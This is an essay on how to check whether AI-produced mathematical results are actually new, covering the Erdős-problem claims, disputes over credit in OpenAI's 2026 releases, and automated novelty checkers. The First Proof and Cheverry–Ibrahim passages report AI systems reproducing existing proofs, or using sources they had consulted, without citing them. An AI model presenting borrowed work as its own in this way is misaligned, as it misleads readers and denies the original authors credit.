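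Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set matched a published construction except inside a three-dimensional subspace. The whole grid has p⁴ points and the subspace has p³, which is about 1% of the grid when p = 101. The sizes of the two sets can therefore differ by at most p³, so their leading terms, which are proportional to p⁴, are equal. AlphaEvolve's changes affect only the smaller terms. They can still amount to a small improvement, because records for these sets already depend on smaller terms, but the main idea was already in the earlier paper.

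Comparing the two sets can't show whether the language model reproduced the published construction from its training data or the search found it independently.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

A theorem has no coordinates to compare, so a checker has to find out whether somebody has already proved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X without this check that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

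Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, objected. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on the site means only that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

The phrase "found solutions" can mean working out proofs or locating papers that contain them, and readers assumed the first. The theorems were true and the papers were real, but the researchers had relied on a status label that one person maintains. An email to that person before the announcement would probably have revealed the mistake.

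GPT-5 was still useful, because it found papers that a specialist who keeps a list of these problems had overlooked. Terence Tao sees literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, especially where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms. A successful search is easy to check, because anyone can read the paper it finds.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that were still open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August the company released results resolving three more, numbers 146, 180 and 183 on Bloom's list. The 2025 episode therefore does little to justify dismissing a new claim, but it is still worth asking who checked that the problem was open.

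Even when a theorem was open, its proof may use older ideas. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues give a short version of the unit distance argument that people could verify. They say the argument relies crucially on ideas that can be attributed, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of authors. The theorem was still new, and much human mathematics builds on older ideas in the same way.

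### Sorting the October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was too large for specialists to trace every idea in this way. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, sorted the ideas in 38 of its 372 problems, chosen because the problems are prominent. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, read the material for each problem, usually picked out up to three devices such as a lemma or a construction, and compared them with earlier work. It then gave each device one of four grades:

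- **New** means that the comparison found no precedent, even if the parts are classical.
- **New combination** means that the ingredients are established but their combination or application appears new.
- **Incremental** means a variation on an established technique.
- **Unclear** means that the evidence did not support a definite grade.

Xie gives no totals because many problems have mixed labels and nobody has independently validated them. Counting the current labels gives rough totals.

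| Overall label | Problems |
|---|---|
| New only, or leaning that way | 17 |
| Partly new and partly a combination, or on the border | 11 |
| New combination only | 9 |
| Incremental | 1 |

A typical application of old knowledge is the proof that the much-studied Thompson's group F lacks a property called amenability. The proof uses a 1983 theorem about maps with no nearly fixed points, and the comparison found no earlier use of that theorem for this purpose.

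The scheme has no grade for an idea that was already known, so the table doesn't rule out rediscoveries. Xie records uncited earlier work separately. Ten of the 38 problems have such an entry, and one of those entries is marked as an incomplete comparison. The proof of a new bound on the speed of matrix multiplication is labelled new, but part of it follows a template in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that the manuscript does not cite.

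The most informative entry concerns the equations for a cloud of fast charged particles. The manuscript bounds the total push on a particle over a short time, an idea related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, so the source was available to the model while it worked, but the manuscript never mentions it.

At least four of the 38 results were closely related to work that appeared before the release. Crouzeix's conjecture, for example, says that applying a polynomial to a matrix A gives a matrix whose size is at most twice the polynomial's largest value on a certain region determined by A. Three preprints from 2026 present proofs for polynomials with ordinary numbers as coefficients. OpenAI's manuscript allows matrices as coefficients, and one of the preprints explains why its proof does not directly extend to that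 case. It would therefore be wrong to describe OpenAI's result as already proved or as open until October.

Xie's labels are most useful for deciding what a specialist should read first. The searches were uneven, and for some entries the model relied partly on its existing knowledge without a fresh search. GPT-6, made by the company whose papers were under review, helped with the later mathematical review. Xie warns that the search could have missed a technique in an unpublished talk or a Russian paper from the 1980s.

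### Whether the model could have recalled the idea

OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. OpenAI's first announcement said there had been no progress on the main result of any of the problems in at least ten years, but the company later removed that statement.

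One of the two is the new upper bound on sphere-packing density in high dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to how the manuscript presents a tool called the Mellin transform. For a function g that depends only on the distance r from the origin, this is

Mg(z) = ∫ g(r) r^(z−1) dr,

with the integral running over all positive r. In d dimensions, the Fourier transform ĝ then satisfies

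Mĝ(z) = π^(d/2−z) · Γ(z/2)/Γ((d−z)/2) · Mg(d−z),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. Taking a Fourier transform thus amounts to replacing z by d − z and multiplying by a known factor. This helps with Cohn–Elkies functions, because their sign conditions apply to a function and its Fourier transform together.

The formula is standard, so the question is who first used it on Cohn–Elkies functions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, points to section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and says that a plain web search for the three key terms returned that paper first. In OpenAI's manuscript of 1 August, the section that introduces the transform cites reference works for the formulas but not the 2016 paper.

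Anyone can check this part of Miller's case, and it is strong. He also infers that the model must have absorbed the 2016 paper in training. That is plausible but harder to establish, because a specialist might independently choose the Mellin transform for functions that depend only on distance. The charge also does not undermine the main theorem, which proves a rate that other mathematicians had conjectured in 2020. The manuscript credits the conjecture to them, and Miller says he is deeply impressed by the result.

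The other disputed result is the construction of a group that is not sofic. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as desired. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. The Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest says that the proof relies crucially on earlier results by its researcher Gábor Kun and on his joint work with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but blamed the company's publicity for suggesting that the field had been stuck.

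OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It promised "small updates" to the paper. Miller said on 16 August that he had still received no response. In the announcement, OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would be misleading. This concerns who produced the proof, whereas Miller and Fournier-Facio were asking whose ideas it contains.

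Human judges saw similar behaviour under more controlled conditions in the second batch of First Proof's unpublished research problems, which appeared in June 2026. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) summarises their findings. Systems did better on problems that resembled published results, and in several cases they translated an existing proof line by line, keeping its terminology and notation, without citing it. So unusual notation shared with an older paper is one of the few signs of recall that an outsider can see. Publication dates also help, since a model can't have learned a paper that appeared after its training ended, though it may have found the paper through a web search during the run.

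Unpublished ideas are much harder to trace. For months before the August release, Thom and a colleague had discussed extensions of the work with Kun in ChatGPT. Thom asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could access them as it worked. According to messages that Thom published, quoted in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, OpenAI replied "that did not happen" and gave no explanation. Thom was suspicious partly because he did not consider the approach he shared with Kun to be the main one in the field. But that approach had been published, so the model could have learned it without access to any private conversation.

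A similar dispute, over unpublished work by outside mathematicians, followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The CyberSec Guru reports that OpenAI denied accessing any specific user data but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom pointed out that his own answer had contained no such qualification.

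These statements are compatible if the reply to Thom concerned only direct access during the run, but outsiders cannot confirm even that. They would need logs of the run to see what the model retrieved, and records of the training data to see whether it included particular conversations. OpenAI holds both. Until someone independent inspects them, a checker can say that a published idea was available to the model, but not whether a private one was.

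### Automated novelty checks

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is new. Porto built a program called AViD Journal to assess whether theorems are new. It uses a language model to translate the theorem statements in a mathematical paper into Lean, then runs up to four checks on each.

1. Six of Lean's automatic proof commands try to prove the statement, with a time limit of 10 or 30 seconds each. If one succeeds, the program labels the theorem trivial.
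2. The program looks for the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's library.
3. If Mathlib has no match, it searches two large indexes. One has 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints since 1991, and the other has 8.07 million from journals and textbooks going back to 1826. A language model then judges whether each candidate is equivalent to the theorem, more general, more special or different.
4. If Mathlib does have a match, the program can compare the two proofs by the lemmas they use.

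For the last step, let A and B be the sets of lemmas in the two proofs. Their distance is

1 − (number of lemmas in both)/(number of lemmas in at least one),

and the program counts proofs as different when this is more than 0.5. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 lemmas, which gives 0.72. But Euclid's and Euler's very different proofs that there are infinitely many primes came out at exactly 0.5, because in Lean both had shrunk to a call to the same library theorem. The number therefore compares Lean versions of proofs, which may be far from the ideas in them. Porto's tests on real papers used only the statements, so this step never ran on them.

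For those tests, Porto collected 26 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because the results were already known. He examined five of them closely, along with five ordinary papers. The program translated four of the withdrawn papers and three of the ordinary ones into Lean. Porto judged the translations faithful for all four withdrawn papers and for none of the ordinary ones. The program detected no duplication in the four withdrawn papers.

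This happened because the earlier works were missing from the indexes. Of the 26 withdrawn papers, 12 name the work that anticipated them. Porto searched both indexes for the exact name of each of these earlier works and found none. Most of them dated from before 1991. One withdrawn paper repeated a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. The program did retrieve a related work for that paper, but it matched a different result, which the author had credited to somebody else.

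Before Porto corrected it, the program had also wrongly reported results as already known. It declared a 2012 paper a duplicate of one from 2018, and it found three of the papers in its own indexes and reported them as copies of themselves. A similar tool needs to exclude later works and the paper under test.

The indexes should be better at finding recent duplicates. After Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, families of related counterexamples were circulating within days. All of this work was public immediately, so a search could find it. But Porto's program dates preprints only to the month, which isn't precise enough to tell who was first.

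*QuantumNovelty* (Kashani, 2026) describes a system that reviews quantum computing papers using a list of known results instead of an index of theorems. The system aims to separate rediscoveries, results that fall between known ones, and results that beat a known one outright. Suppose the list contains one circuit with 100 gates and an error of 1%, and another with 200 gates and an error of 0.1%. A circuit with 150 gates and an error of 0.5% falls between them and beats neither. One with 100 gates and an error of 0.5% beats the first, because it has the same number of gates and a lower error. The test needs no language model and suits numerical records well. In trials, Kashani's automatic checks caught every planted exaggeration and raised no false alarms.

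Those trials show that the rules work when the relevant facts are supplied. Kashani does not claim that the system judges as well as human experts. If a list omits an earlier circuit, a rediscovery of that circuit would pass as a real gain. The system's own literature search on the topic of Kashani's paper returned some useful references along with articles about managing energy in buildings.

### What an empty search is worth

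A search that finds an earlier proof can settle the question, because people can read the proof and compare. How much an empty search shows depends on how likely it was to find a proof if one existed. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 30% chance that a result is already in print. If the search would find an existing source nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4%. If it would find one only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%.

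Porto's exact-name searches found none of 12 known sources. With so few cases, the true success rate for such sources could still be as high as about 22%. Even at that rate, an empty search would lower the 30% chance that the result was already known only to 25%. These sources were probably hard to find, since the withdrawn papers had missed them too. But if an agent has unknowingly repeated a result, the earlier source is also likely to be hard to find.

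Searching even a complete index would miss some matches. The older theorem may use different terms, or it may be a more general statement from which the new one follows in a few lines. A construction may survive only as a file of coordinates, with no description that a text search could find. A useful report of a search that finds nothing therefore lists the indexes, dates and languages covered, and the equivalent forms of the statement or object that the checker tried.

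It also names the specialists who looked at the result. Miller had not intended to review OpenAI's sphere-packing proof. A friend showed him the announcement on the morning of 3 August, and near the top of the second page he recognised the step from the 2016 paper.
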